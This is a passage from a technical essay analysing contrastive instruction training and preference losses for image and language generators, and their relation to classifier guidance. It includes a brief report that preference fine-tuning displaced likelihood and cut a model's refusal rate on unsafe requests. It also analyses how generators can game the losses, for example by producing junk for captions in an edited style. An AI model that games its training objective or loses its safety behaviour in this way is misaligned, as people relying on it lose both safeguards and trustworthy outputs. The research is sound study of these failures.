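$$\beta h(x,c)=\log\frac{p(c|x)}{q(c|x)}+f(x),$$

where $f$ can be any function of the output.

If the loss is minimised exactly, the generator contains a classifier of instructions. Multiplying $q(c|x)$ by $\exp(\beta h(x,c))$ for each instruction and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the instruction posterior, because the unknown $f(x)$ cancels in the rescaling. It doesn't cancel in the generator's own probabilities $p(x|c)$, and the theorem guarantees nothing about those, so a model could classify every instruction correctly and still generate badly.

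Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) published a close relative of this formula in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*. For a loss that trains a scorer to pick out the right condition for a fixed output, they give the best score as $\log p(x|c)$ plus any function of $x$. By Bayes' rule, this equals PMI plus a different function of $x$, which agrees with the formula above when the negatives are randomly chosen instructions. They also point out that a known generator can serve as the scorer without further training.

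Output contrasts have a matching result. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, derived DPO as the ranking form of NCE with one negative, where the rejected answer is the noise sample. Here the free function depends on the instruction instead of the output. A generator's probabilities must add up to one over all outputs for each instruction, which determines a free function of the instruction. For an instruction contrast, the same requirement gives only one equation per instruction, far too few to determine a value of $f$ for every possible output.

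The generator must also be able to represent the optimum. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies the corresponding condition for DPO, which is how closely scores built from a generator's probabilities can approximate the best log-odds. For instruction contrasts, the requirement that probabilities add up to one does not in principle prevent the generator from representing the optimum, provided that some possible outputs never occur in the training data. The generator can make $f$ low enough on the training outputs and put the leftover probability on the outputs that never occur. But a real network shares its weights across all instructions and outputs, so it may not get close to the optimum.

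### Where Bayes' rule enters

Xian and colleagues reach the same loss from the Bradley-Terry model instead of NCE. After they apply Bayes' rule, the score of a caption is

$$r(x,c)=\beta h(x,c)-\beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

and the last two terms cancel when two captions compete for one image. If we solve for $\beta h$ and compare the result with the NCE formula, those two terms turn out to be $f(x)$ with the sign reversed.

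The comparison adds something that the Bradley-Terry model leaves open, namely what the score $r$ is. Nobody ranked these captions by taste. One caption came with the image, and a known procedure produced the other, so the score must be $\log p(c|x)/q(c|x)$, up to a function of the image. In their derivation the score is also $\beta\log p^*(c|x)/p_{\text{ref}}(c|x)$ plus a function of the image, so

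$$p^*(c|x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(c|x)\left[\frac{p(c|x)}{q(c|x)}\right]^{1/\beta}.$$

So the distribution that Xian and colleagues call optimal is the reference model's instruction posterior, adjusted using the information in the comparisons. It generally differs from the true instruction posterior.

### The negatives set the baseline

The log-ratio compares matching instructions with negative ones, so changing the source of the negatives changes what a perfectly trained model learns. The table follows from the formula by substitution.

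| Source of negative instructions | Best $\beta h(x,c)$, apart from a function of $x$ |
|---|---|
| All instructions, equally often | $\log p(c\mid x)$ |
| Instructions shuffled between outputs | $\mathrm{PMI}(x,c)$ |
| Instructions that fit a coarse view $x'$ of the output | $\log p(c\mid x)/p(c\mid x')$ |
| Instructions drawn from the true posterior | 0 |

Shuffling captions between images gives negatives from $q(c)=p(c)$, so the log-ratio becomes PMI. Ma and Collins use the same reasoning to explain the older finding that the inner product of two word vectors learned by word2vec estimates the PMI of the two words, up to a constant.

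The third row adapts a theorem from *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues, 2021). Let $x'$ be a blurred copy of a photograph, in which one can see a brown animal on grass but not tell which animal it is. If the negatives are captions that fit the blurred copy, the best score measures only what the sharp photograph adds. It can separate "dog" from "calf", but it carries no information about grass, because the negatives mention grass as often as the true captions do.

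This is a good reason to use near misses when a generator already gets the overall scene right. It also means the log-ratio alone may be a poor classifier for coarse distinctions. If training never compares forest captions with kitchen captions, directly or through a chain of intermediate captions, the loss does not determine their relative scores.

In the last row, the extreme case, the negative comes from the same distribution as the matching instruction, so nothing separates them and the best score is constant. Yet Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that resembles the data. For a normalised model, noise with exactly the same distribution as the data gives an error variance only twice the theoretical minimum with one noise sample per data point, and 1.1 times the minimum with ten. NCE still works in this case because it adds the known $\log p_{\text{noise}}$ back in, and without that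 correction the information in the noise distribution is lost.

Zhang and Stratos (2021), in *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation*, studied uncorrected losses with hard negatives, meaning wrong answers that the current model scores highly. They pointed out that earlier theorists, including Ma and Collins, had assumed negatives that don't depend on the given item. They treated the hard-negative loss as a biased substitute for ordinary cross-entropy over all possible answers. In tests on entity linking, which matches a name in a text to the right entry in a knowledge base, hard negatives produced much less bias than random ones and improved results for every architecture they tried.

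However, one of their theorems needs correcting. They claim that the bias vanishes when the model is already correct and the negatives are drawn independently from the model's own distribution. The real answer and the negative are then two draws from the same distribution, so a constant score minimises the loss, and the correct model usually doesn't. For example, if two answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, training with one negative per example pushes a correct model away from those probabilities.

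Their practical recipe partly avoids this problem by excluding the matching instruction from the negatives. If there is one negative, drawn from the true posterior with the matching instruction excluded, the score that minimises the loss is $-\log(1-p(c|x))$ plus a function of $x$. This score ranks the instructions correctly but compresses the gaps between them. With posteriors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the trained log-ratios imply odds of 1.75 between the first two instructions instead of 2, and 1.29 between the last two instead of 3. Hard negatives can therefore produce a useful ranking without accurate probabilities.

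### Learning the editor's habits

An edited caption depends on the original caption as well as on the image. Ceylan and Gutmann (2018), in *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models*, analysed negatives of this kind, which are altered copies of real items. Write $e(c_2|c_1)$ for the probability that the editor turns caption $c_1$ into $c_2$. Applied to captions for a fixed image, their theorem implies that an uncorrected loss is lowest when

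$$\beta[h(x,c_1)-h(x,c_2)]=\log\frac{p(c_1|x)}{p(c_2|x)}+\log\frac{e(c_2|c_1)}{e(c_1|c_2)}.$$

The last term vanishes if the editor makes each change as often as its reverse, for example changing "inside" to "outside" as often as "outside" to "inside". Ceylan and Gutmann mostly used symmetric edits, adding random noise to each data point. On data concentrated near a thin ring, this cut the estimation error to about a tenth of that of ordinary NCE, whose noise mostly fell in the empty middle of the ring.

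Language models edit asymmetrically. Suppose a model adds "in morning mist" to one in 20 plain forest captions but deletes it from only one in 200 misty ones. If the two captions are equally likely for some photograph, the trained log-ratio gives odds of 10 to 1 for the plain caption. The asymmetry multiplies the odds in favour of the plain caption by ten for every other photograph too, including misty ones.

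The editor in TPO, Gemini, is probably biased in this direction. Xian and colleagues describe removing objects as one kind of content edit, but the strategies listed in their template don't include deletion. They do include inserting new elements, adding adjectives, enriching the background and introducing weather. A model that fitted the resulting comparisons perfectly would favour sparse captions over detailed ones more than the images justify. Deleting words to make negatives would create the opposite bias.

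When the edit ratios are consistent with one another across all captions, the editor has the same effect as a fixed distribution $q(c)$, which repeated editing would eventually reach. Otherwise, no log-ratio can satisfy every pair, and minimising the loss gives a compromise between them.

Editing can also leave traces in the wording. *SugarCrepe* (2023) examined existing tests that require a model to pick an image's true caption over slightly altered ones. A common-sense plausibility model and a grammar model, both without access to the images, beat the best CLIP models on nearly all of these tests because many altered captions were nonsensical or clumsy. Filtering doesn't fully remove these traces. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) kept only altered captions to which a language model assigned about the same likelihood as the originals, and still had to balance the data with three text-only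 models to reduce the remaining bias.

These tests measure models that are already trained, but a training set with the same flaws would reward the same shortcuts. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CLIP fine-tuned on altered captions. For one photograph of brown grass, the original CLIP gave "brown grass" a score of 0.236 and the false caption "blue grass" 0.240. After fine-tuning, "brown grass" scored higher, at 0.152 against 0.143. But "chestnut grass", which is also accurate, dropped to 0.134, below the false caption.

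The formula suggests one explanation. If "chestnut" is rare in ordinary captions and more common in edited ones, then $p(c|x)/q(c|x)$ is low even for an image that fits the word. A generator might not behave exactly like CLIP, but the same ratio determines its log-ratio. The labels in this kind of training record which caption came with the image, not which caption is true. An edited caption that remains true is still a valid negative under NCE, and its score falls to the extent that the editor overproduces it.

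One remedy, used by Kamath and colleagues, is to add accurate rewordings to the training data, so that a changed word no longer signals a false caption. This raised the score for "chestnut grass" to 0.241, against 0.240 for "brown grass" and 0.231 for "blue grass". *HNC* (2026) instead chooses replacement details with the same frequencies as in the true captions, so that no particular word gives away a false one.

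The most direct remedy is NCE's built-in correction, which for edited captions adds $\log e(c^-|c^+)/e(c^+|c^-)$ inside the sigmoid so that the learned log-ratio no longer reflects the editor's tendencies. Neither TPO nor CPO includes such a term. Estimating it would be feasible if a language model writes the edits, since such a model can assign probabilities to an edit and its reverse. It would be much harder for CPO, which produces a negative pose map by generating a picture and running a detector on it.

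### Two classifiers in one model

A trained generator can classify instructions in two ways. One uses the log-ratio, which requires the reference model. The other ignores the reference model and compares the raw likelihoods $p_{\text{trained}}(x|c)$. The two generally disagree, because

$$p_{\text{trained}}(x|c)=p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\left[\frac{p(c|x)}{q(c|x)}\right]^{1/\beta}e^{f(x)/\beta}.$$

If the reference model already contains evidence about the instruction, the raw likelihood counts that evidence twice.

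Take two equally common captions, "inside" and "outside", and a picture for which the true posterior of "inside" is 6/7. Let the reference generator be exact, use shuffled captions as negatives, and set $\beta=1$. The reference model gives odds of 6 to 1 for "inside". Perfect training makes the log-ratio give odds of 6 to 1 as well. The raw likelihood multiplies them, for odds of 36 to 1 and a posterior of 36/37. In general, it gives the squared posterior, rescaled to add up to one. For other values of $\beta$, the exponent is $1+1/\beta$ instead of 2, so smaller values make the raw likelihood more overconfident. (The $\beta=5000$ in TPO isn't comparable, because it multiplies denoising errors and not log-probabilities.)

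Squaring can change which caption ranks first only if some captions are more common than others. Suppose 90% of all captions are "inside", and the true posterior for a certain picture is 0.6 for "inside" and 0.4 for "outside". With shuffled negatives, combining the raw likelihood with the correct prior gives weights proportional to $0.6^2/0.9=0.4$ for "inside" and $0.4^2/0.1=1.6$ for "outside". The less likely caption, "outside", therefore gets 80% of the probability.

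This affects how to measure what training has achieved. Diffusion classifiers normally compare raw denoising errors, and so does the "implicit preference score" that Xian and colleagues use to measure how strongly a model favours a true caption over an edited one. They compute both errors with the trained model, at one intermediate noise level and with three draws of noise, and don't subtract the reference model's errors. A larger gap between the errors after training could reflect better discrimination, but it could also come from counting the same evidence twice. Accuracy on held-out captions would help separate these possibilities, because doubling every log-odds value widens the gap without correcting any wrong choices.

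### Where practical losses depart from the formula

The derivation assumes a logistic loss and exact log-probabilities. Language models can satisfy both assumptions, but diffusion models replace the exact log-probabilities with a bound on the likelihood. Each training step evaluates that bound at one random noise level.

Computing the loss at one noise level at a time changes the ideal solution. In an exact likelihood, different noise levels contribute different amounts of evidence about the caption, and only their total has to equal the log-odds. The one-level loss is lowest when every level, after scaling, gives the full log-odds by itself. No network can do this at the highest noise levels, where almost nothing of the picture remains. The trained model is therefore a compromise between levels, and even the best achievable network need not give the log-ratio in the formula.

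Safeguards against unstable training cause further departures. Xian and colleagues cap the denoising error under an edited caption at a fixed amount above the reference model's error. Past the cap, that caption stops contributing to the gradient, so training no longer distinguishes a slightly wrong caption from a completely wrong one.

The hinge in CPO has a similar effect. With the sigmoid weight that Lyu and colleagues presumably used, the gradient inside the margin is the same as for the logistic loss. Outside the margin, examples that favour the stronger map contribute no gradient, while any that favour the other map still contribute one in the opposite direction. The hinge therefore preserves weak evidence but caps strong evidence at the margin.

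TKTO departs furthest from the formula, because its loss contains a sigmoid without a logarithm. Suppose true and edited captions are equally frequent in training, and hold the baseline $z_0$ fixed. For a given image and caption, the expected loss is then a constant minus a positive multiple of

$$[p(c|x)-q(c|x)]\,\sigma(\beta h(x,c)-z_0).$$

This has no finite optimum unless the two probabilities are equal. If the caption is slightly more common as a true caption than as an edited one, the loss keeps falling as $h$ rises, and if it is slightly less common, the loss keeps falling as $h$ drops. Minimising TKTO exactly would therefore give a yes-or-no answer for each caption, as far as the generator's normalisation allows, instead of a probability. Taking the logarithm of each sigmoid restores a finite optimum, as in the two-term loss of Condition Contrastive Alignment, a fine-tuning method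 for image generators.

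## Can a model recognise instructions perfectly and still generate badly?

It can, and a generator with only three possible outputs is enough to show how. Suppose two instructions, $c_1$ and $c_2$, are equally common. Output A usually goes with $c_1$, output B usually goes with $c_2$, and output N is neutral:

| | A | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p(x\mid c_1)$ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| $p(x\mid c_2)$ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

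By Bayes' rule, the posterior of $c_1$ is 6/7 given A, 1/7 given B and 1/2 given N.

Now train a generator on outputs from this distribution. The instruction behind each output is the matching one, and the other instruction is the negative. Leaving out the reference model keeps the arithmetic short, so the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log p(x|c^+)-\log p(x|c^-)\big).$$

It is lowest when A is six times as probable under $c_1$ as under $c_2$, B is six times as probable under $c_2$ as under $c_1$, and N is equally probable under both. Many generators meet these conditions. With the outputs in the order A, B, N, they are

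$$p(x|c_1)=\Big(\frac{6g}{7},\ \frac{g}{7},\ 1-g\Big),\qquad p(x|c_2)=\Big(\frac{g}{7},\ \frac{6g}{7},\ 1-g\Big)$$

for any $g$ between 0 and 1. The number $g$ is the chance of generating A or B instead of N, and its true value is 0.7. The table compares three of these generators. "Ordinary loss" is the average of $-\log p(x|c)$ on the true data, which standard generative training minimises.

| $g$ | $p(A\mid c_1)$ | $p(B\mid c_1)$ | $p(N\mid c_1)$ | Posterior of $c_1$ given A | Contrast loss | Ordinary loss |
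|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 6/7 | 0.495 | 0.898 |
| 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 6/7 | 0.495 | 2.170 |
| 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.993 | 6/7 | 0.495 | 3.762 |

The generator in the last row produces N 993 times out of 1,000, whatever the instruction, but its instruction posterior is still exactly right for every output.

It also has almost no *instruction sensitivity*, which is how much the distribution of outputs changes when the instruction changes. One measure is the largest change that switching instructions can make to the probability of any set of outputs. In this example it equals $5g/7$, which is 0.5 for the true generator and 0.005 for the one in the last row. So a loss meant to make a generator follow instructions can be fully minimised by one whose outputs barely depend on them.

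The ordinary loss does not have this defect. It depends on $g$ through $-0.7\log g-0.3\log(1-g)$, which is lowest at $g=0.7$.

### One unknown for every output

The freedom comes from $f(x)$, the undetermined function of the output in the optimum formula. Contrasting outputs leaves a function of the instruction undetermined instead, and normalisation fixes that function. But normalisation gives only one equation per instruction, and $f$ has one unknown per output. The example has three unknowns and two equations, which leaves $g$ free. With 100,000 captions and a million possible pictures, at least 900,000 numbers would stay free. In effect, the loss does not determine the output marginal, which in the example is $g/2$ for A, $g/2$ for B and $1-g$ for N.

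Normalisation can sometimes rule out every incorrect solution. Without N, the example would have two unknowns and two equations, and the only solution would be the correct one, with probabilities 6/7 and 1/7. But real generators have far more possible outputs than their training data has instructions.

Ma and Collins's ranking objective has a single best parameter setting exactly when a condition they call identifiability holds. The condition requires that no two parameter settings give scores that differ only by a function of the given item. For instruction contrasts the given item is the output, and the condition fails because changing $g$ from 0.7 to 0.07 shifts $\log p(x|c)$ by an amount that depends only on the output. Under both instructions, the change lowers $\log p(x|c)$ by 2.30 for A and B and raises it by 1.13 for N.

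The failure does not harm the instruction posterior, which is correct in every row of the table, but it causes problems when the same parameters are used to generate outputs.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, object to instruction contrasts on related grounds. They work on vision-language models, where the instruction is an image and a question, and the output is a written answer. In their view, ignoring DPO's uncancelled normalisers, $Z(c^+)$ and $Z(c^-)$, shifts the decision boundary arbitrarily for each training example. The objection is fair if the aim is to recover the score DPO uses to compare outputs. But the same loss is consistent for the instruction posterior, so bias is less of a problem than the loss's failure to constrain the output marginal.

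Normalisation also protects output contrasts less well in practice than in theory. *Direct Preference Optimization* assumed that preferences are noisy, but in a finite dataset each pair usually occurs once, with one winner. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two outputs grows, regardless of the winner's own probability. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that the best solutions under this loss include models that move nearly all probability to answers absent from the training data.

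### Starting from a good generator

Putting the reference model back into the loss does not remove the freedom. If the reference model is exact and $\beta=1$, the best generators in the example become

$$p(x|c_1)=\Big(\frac{36g}{37},\ \frac{g}{37},\ 1-g\Big),\qquad p(x|c_2)=\Big(\frac{g}{37},\ \frac{36g}{37},\ 1-g\Big),$$

and $g$ is as free as before.

The reference model does provide a good starting point. Training begins at its weights and usually stops after a short run, and gradient steps don't systematically move along directions in which the loss is flat. Suppose the three-output generator has a separate adjustable score for each output under each instruction, starts from the true probabilities, and takes small, exact gradient steps. It ends at $g\approx0.83$. The share of N drops from 30% to 17%, because A gains more probability under $c_1$ than B loses. The marginal has drifted,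 but far less than in the collapse shown in the table.

A neural network has weaker protection because it shares weights between outputs, so a step that separates two captions for one picture can also change the probabilities of many other outputs. Noise in the training steps can also move the model in directions where the loss is flat and does not correct the drift.

Low learning rates and early stopping limit both effects. Xian and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for their caption contrasts, a tenth of the rate in the preceding fine-tuning stage. They also generated pictures from 500 held-out prompts and kept the checkpoint whose pictures scored best. This is sensible because the contrast loss can't detect this kind of drift.

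### What the image methods had to add

These precautions were not enough for TPO. The pictures deteriorated after several hundred steps of either version, which is why Xian and colleagues capped the error under edited captions. In the loss, they replaced $e_\theta(x,c^-)$ with

$$\min\big(e_\theta(x,c^-),\ e_{\text{ref}}(x,c^-)+\lambda_{\text{bound}}\big).$$

Once an example passes the cap, training can reduce its loss only by lowering $e_\theta(x,c^+)$, the error under the true caption. For these clipped examples, contrastive training therefore becomes a kind of ordinary diffusion fine-tuning.

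Xian and colleagues attribute the deterioration to the variance that the negative term introduces, and do not mention the output marginal. The two explanations are compatible. High variance would explain why the model fluctuates so much, and the free marginal would explain why the loss doesn't correct the damage.

Lyu and colleagues added the ordinary loss explicitly to CPO because the contrast alone diverges from the original diffusion objective. Their total loss is

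$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{CPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon'-\epsilon_\theta(x_{t'},t',c^+)\|^2,$$

with a fresh draw of noise and noise level for the second term. They varied $\lambda$ on the ADE20K segmentation task, training for 10,000 steps each time. Higher mIoU and lower FID are better.

| Model | mIoU | FID |
|---|---|---|
| ControlNet++, before CPO | 43.64 | 30.24 |
| CPO, $\lambda=0$ | 46.01 | 31.37 |
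| CPO, $\lambda=0.05$ | 44.81 | 30.30 |
| CPO, $\lambda=0.15$ | 44.09 | 29.98 |
| CPO, $\lambda=1$ | 39.01 | 30.80 |

Without the ordinary loss, the generator followed the segmentation maps best but had the worst FID. Giving the ordinary loss a weight of 0.05 brought FID back to its starting level but lost half the gain in control. One would expect this if the contrast improved recognition while letting the marginal distribution drift, though a drift of about one FID point is mild. Lyu and colleagues give no error bars and note that people can't always see the loss of quality.

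The first example in this section has no trade-off between the two losses, because the true generator minimises both. Any positive weight on the ordinary loss would therefore select that generator without raising the other loss. CPO does have a trade-off, because its hinge pushes every pair towards a fixed margin, regardless of how strongly the image supports one map over the other. Meeting that margin can require a generator more confident than the data justify, which the ordinary loss penalises.

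The bottom row is worse than the starting model on both measures. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary loss overwhelmed the contrast and pulled the model back towards the original ControlNet, which scores only 32.55 on this task. That seems right, because the starting model, ControlNet++, got much of its control from a loss that this training omitted.

The margin also seems to help a little. At almost the same mIoU, FID was 30.30 with a margin of 0.01, 30.47 with a margin of 0.1, and 30.79 when the push had no limit.

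Neither method collapsed as completely as the three-output example could. The work on Condition Contrastive Alignment reports a more severe case, in which DPO on mismatched class labels made an image generator collapse.

### When the preferred output becomes less likely

Ordinary DPO has a well-documented version of the same problem, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss falls and the gap between preferred and rejected outputs widens, but the preferred outputs become less probable. The lost probability goes to outputs outside the comparison, which may be just as good or much worse.

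In an experiment with a single prompt and one-word answers, training the small language model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and raised that of "Yes". This happened because a language model scores each word by comparing its internal state with a vector for that word, and the training moves the state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels most of what the two words have in common, so the remaining direction can fit "Yes" better than "No".

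This displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to other answers, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose two answers the model represented most similarly prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also links displacement to pairs whose answers are similar by model-dependent measures.

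Similarity within a pair can't be the full explanation. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on one example works as intended, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable while barely changing unrelated answers. But the step also makes answers similar in meaning to the preferred one more probable, and in a large dataset, such side effects from one example can counteract the training on another. The effect can also change over the course of training. In vision-language training, *ACPO* (2026) reports that the probability of DPO's preferred answers rose at first and then fell markedly after step 1,000, while the gap between them and the rejected answers kept growing.

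Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give a reason why DPO's penalty for leaving the reference model does not stop the answers in the dataset from becoming less likely. They prove that DPO's loss stays the same if the penalty covers only the outputs in the dataset instead of all possible outputs, so nothing in the loss limits the probability of the others. Under this restricted penalty, if some answer outside the dataset scores at least as well as those in it, the best solution cuts the probability of every answer in the dataset to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its original value.

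They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. The DPO-trained model won 51.8% of comparisons against the untrained model after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.63% became less probable in each of the next three. A variant of DPO that penalises an answer more strongly as its probability falls won between 50.6% and 51.0% of comparisons throughout.

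These results support short training. They also show that falling likelihood does not always mean bad output. After the first pass, many preferred summaries had already lost probability, but the DPO-trained model still did slightly better than the untrained one.

For image generators, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, describe the same pattern. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO for 2,000 steps. The denoising errors of both the preferred and the rejected images rose, even as the gap between them widened, and the generated pictures got worse. Write $e^+$ and $e^-$ for the two errors. A small step that lowers $e^+-e^-$ will raise $e^+$ if

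$$\nabla e^+\cdot\nabla e^->\|\nabla e^+\|^2,$$

that is, if the gradient for the rejected image points the same way as the gradient for the preferred one and is large enough. Their remedy is to shrink the rejected image's gradient whenever this threatens to happen.

Their derivation is for two images, but the inequality also applies to two captions for one image, where displacement looks like a greater risk. Both terms then involve the same noisy picture, and the captions may differ by a single word, so the two gradients should be nearly identical. The two sides of the inequality will be close, and small differences will decide whether the picture becomes more or less probable under its true caption. Near-miss captions are useful for teaching fine distinctions, but they may therefore also be the most likely to cause displacement.

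Deng and colleagues guard against this with an *anchor loss*, $-\log\sigma(\beta h(x,c^+))$, which penalises the model when the correct answer becomes less probable than under the reference model. In terms of the theory, the loss discourages low values of $f(x)$ on the training outputs.

### Junk for instructions that look edited

A generator can reduce the loss through a change that affects every instruction alike, but it can also do so by treating edited instructions as a class. If edited captions have a recognisable style, it can behave normally under ordinary captions and produce junk under any caption in that style.

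Suppose the generator makes every training picture 1,000 times less probable under edited captions than the reference model does, and moves the freed probability to junk images. With $\beta=1$ and no change under true captions, the log-ratios differ by $\log1000\approx6.9$ for every pair. The loss is then about 0.001, even though the generator has not compared any caption with its picture.

Even the best solution can generate badly from a caption that occurs only as a negative. The true posterior $p(c|x)$ of such a caption is zero for every picture, so the optimum formula sets its score to minus infinity for every picture. The loss only lowers the probability of the training picture under the edited caption, without providing a target for what the generator should produce instead, so a user who happens to write in the editor's style could get junk.

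This shortcut works only if the edits are recognisable, and automatic edits often are. When *HNC* replaced details in captions, careless substitutions produced phrases such as "a purple dog". When the rules for choosing substitutes were loose, BERT, a language model with no access to the images, could tell true captions from altered ones with 66% accuracy. Xian and colleagues acknowledge that using one language model for all the negatives limits their variety, which would make that model's style easier to learn.

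Altered images cause the same problem when the image is part of the instruction. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, warn that a vision-language model can learn to reject cropped or noisy images because they look corrupted, without checking whether they fit the text. Deng and colleagues raise a similar concern about negative images from a text-to-image generator, which differ from the originals in style and background. They instead edit only one detail of the original image, and report that these negatives improved several training methods besides their own. But editing software can leave traces too. Wu and colleagues therefore make the contrast two-way by also using each altered image as the correct match for its own text, so the model can't succeed by rejecting every altered image.

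The closest measurement comes from CLIP, which does not generate anything. Kamath and colleagues found that the oversensitivity behind the "chestnut grass" error was strongest for the kind of alteration used in training. Models trained against swapped words reacted most to harmless swaps, and those trained against replaced words reacted most to harmless replacements. The original, correct captions also scored lower, much as preferred outputs lose probability under DPO. Adding other correct captions for the same image, instead of close rewordings, often made things worse.

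It is less clear whether TPO's generators learned this shortcut. They did well on prompts that Gemini had not edited, which suggests that they don't produce junk for ordinary requests, and clipping limits how far the error under an edited caption can rise. But the "implicit preference score", the gap between the errors under edited and true captions, would not reveal the problem, because the shortcut widens that gap. A better test would be to generate pictures from the edited captions and check, for example, whether a caption with "inside" changed to "outside" produces a good outdoor scene.

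## How is this training related to classifier guidance?

Instruction contrasts use the instruction posterior to change a generator's weights. Image generators already used the posterior during sampling to steer each picture towards its instruction, a technique called *guidance*. Guidance aims at a particular distribution of outputs. Condition Contrastive Alignment (CCA), an instruction-contrast method from 2024, tries to train a generator to produce that distribution without guidance.

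### Steering a picture with a classifier

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Dhariwal and Nichol trained a classifier to guess the class of an image from a noisy version $x_t$. While the diffusion model removed the noise, the classifier's gradient showed which small changes would make the intended class more probable, and they added those changes to each denoising step. With strength $s$, a step follows the direction

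$$\nabla\log p(x_t|c)+s\,\nabla\log p(c|x_t).$$

The distribution this procedure aims at is

$$p_s(x|c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p(x|c)\left[\frac{p(x|c)}{p(x)}\right]^s,$$

where $Z(c)$ again makes the probabilities add up to one. By Bayes' rule, the bracket equals $p(c|x)/p(c)$. Since $p(c)$ is the same for every output, the bracket is the instruction posterior up to a constant, which $Z(c)$ absorbs. Setting $s=0$ gives the ordinary generator, and larger values favour outputs from which the instruction is easier to guess.

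Ho and Salimans removed the separate classifier in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They trained a single network both with and without instructions, which developers usually do by deleting the instruction from about 10% of the training examples. At each sampling step the network predicts the noise twice, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t,c)+s\,[\epsilon(x_t,c)-\epsilon(x_t)].$$

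The difference in brackets is proportional to the gradient of $\log p(c|x_t)$, so the generator acts as its own classifier. Autoregressive image generators, which produce an image token by token as a language model produces text, apply the same formula to their next-token scores.

Picture quality can improve greatly. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the example of DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model that generates pictures of a requested class, whose FID falls from 9.62 to 2.27 at $s=0.5$. (Many papers, including that one, count the scale as $1+s$.) However, the network must run a second time at every step.

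Guidance is also closely linked to preference training. DPO's closed-form solution is exactly $p_s(x|c)$ when the reward is $\log p(c|x)$ and $\beta=1/s$. Guidance therefore gives the outputs one would get by rewarding a generator for making its instruction easy to recognise and penalising it for moving away from the reference model.

### What guidance does to the three-output example

Take the exact generator from the earlier example, which produces A, B and N with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 under $c_1$. Averaged over both instructions, the probabilities are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3. With $s=1$, the unnormalised weights under $c_1$ are

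$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.35}\approx1.029,\qquad \frac{0.1^2}{0.35}\approx0.029,\qquad \frac{0.3^2}{0.3}=0.3.$$

They add up to $Z(c_1)\approx1.357$, and dividing by that gives about 0.758, 0.021 and 0.221.

The generator now almost never produces output B, which suggests the wrong instruction. Although N fits both instructions equally well, it has also lost probability because it carries no information about which one the user gave. Instruction sensitivity rises from 0.5 to 0.74. The outputs under each instruction become less varied, and at $s=3$ the generator would produce A 91% of the time.

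*Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) found the same pattern in a diffusion model of two narrow clusters of numbers around −1 and 1. Guidance pushed samples away from the classifier's decision boundary near zero, and stronger guidance pushed them further. Different classifiers produced very different paths, so errors in the classifier can affect the result.

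If a generator matched the data distribution exactly, guidance could only make it less accurate. Guidance improves the FID of real generators because they spread some probability over blurry or malformed pictures that belong to no class, and favouring recognisable pictures removes many of these. But stronger guidance also removes legitimate variety. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes classifier guidance as raising visual fidelity while noticeably reducing diversity.

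Part of the measured gain could also be an artefact. FID and the Inception Score (IS) rely on an image classifier, and IS is higher when the classifier labels pictures confidently. Ho and Salimans pointed out that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, which changes an image to fool a classifier. Their own method also achieved high fidelity without such gradients, so fooling a classifier can't be the whole explanation.

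The formula for $p_s$ is an idealisation. Guiding the denoising at each noise level is not quite the same as adding noise to the guided distribution of finished images. Autoregressive samplers renormalise after every token, so their distribution also differs slightly from the one given by reweighting whole images.

### Training the guided distribution into the weights

Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment*, wanted the benefits of guidance without the second network run. They noticed that the guided distribution differs from the ordinary one by a quantity that one can learn from existing data:

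$$\frac1s\log\frac{p_s(x|c)}{p(x|c)}=\mathrm{PMI}(x,c)-\frac1s\log Z(c).$$

The left-hand side has the form $\beta h(x,c)$, with $\beta=1/s$ and the generator before fine-tuning as the reference model. So a generator whose log-ratio estimates PMI also generates guided outputs, apart from the term in $Z(c)$.

The training data consist of ordinary labelled images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In each batch, Chen and colleagues keep the images in place and shuffle the labels to get a negative instruction for each one. The loss then scores the matched and mismatched pairs separately:

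$$L_{\text{CCA}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta h(x,c^+)\big)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(-\beta h(x,c^-)\big).$$

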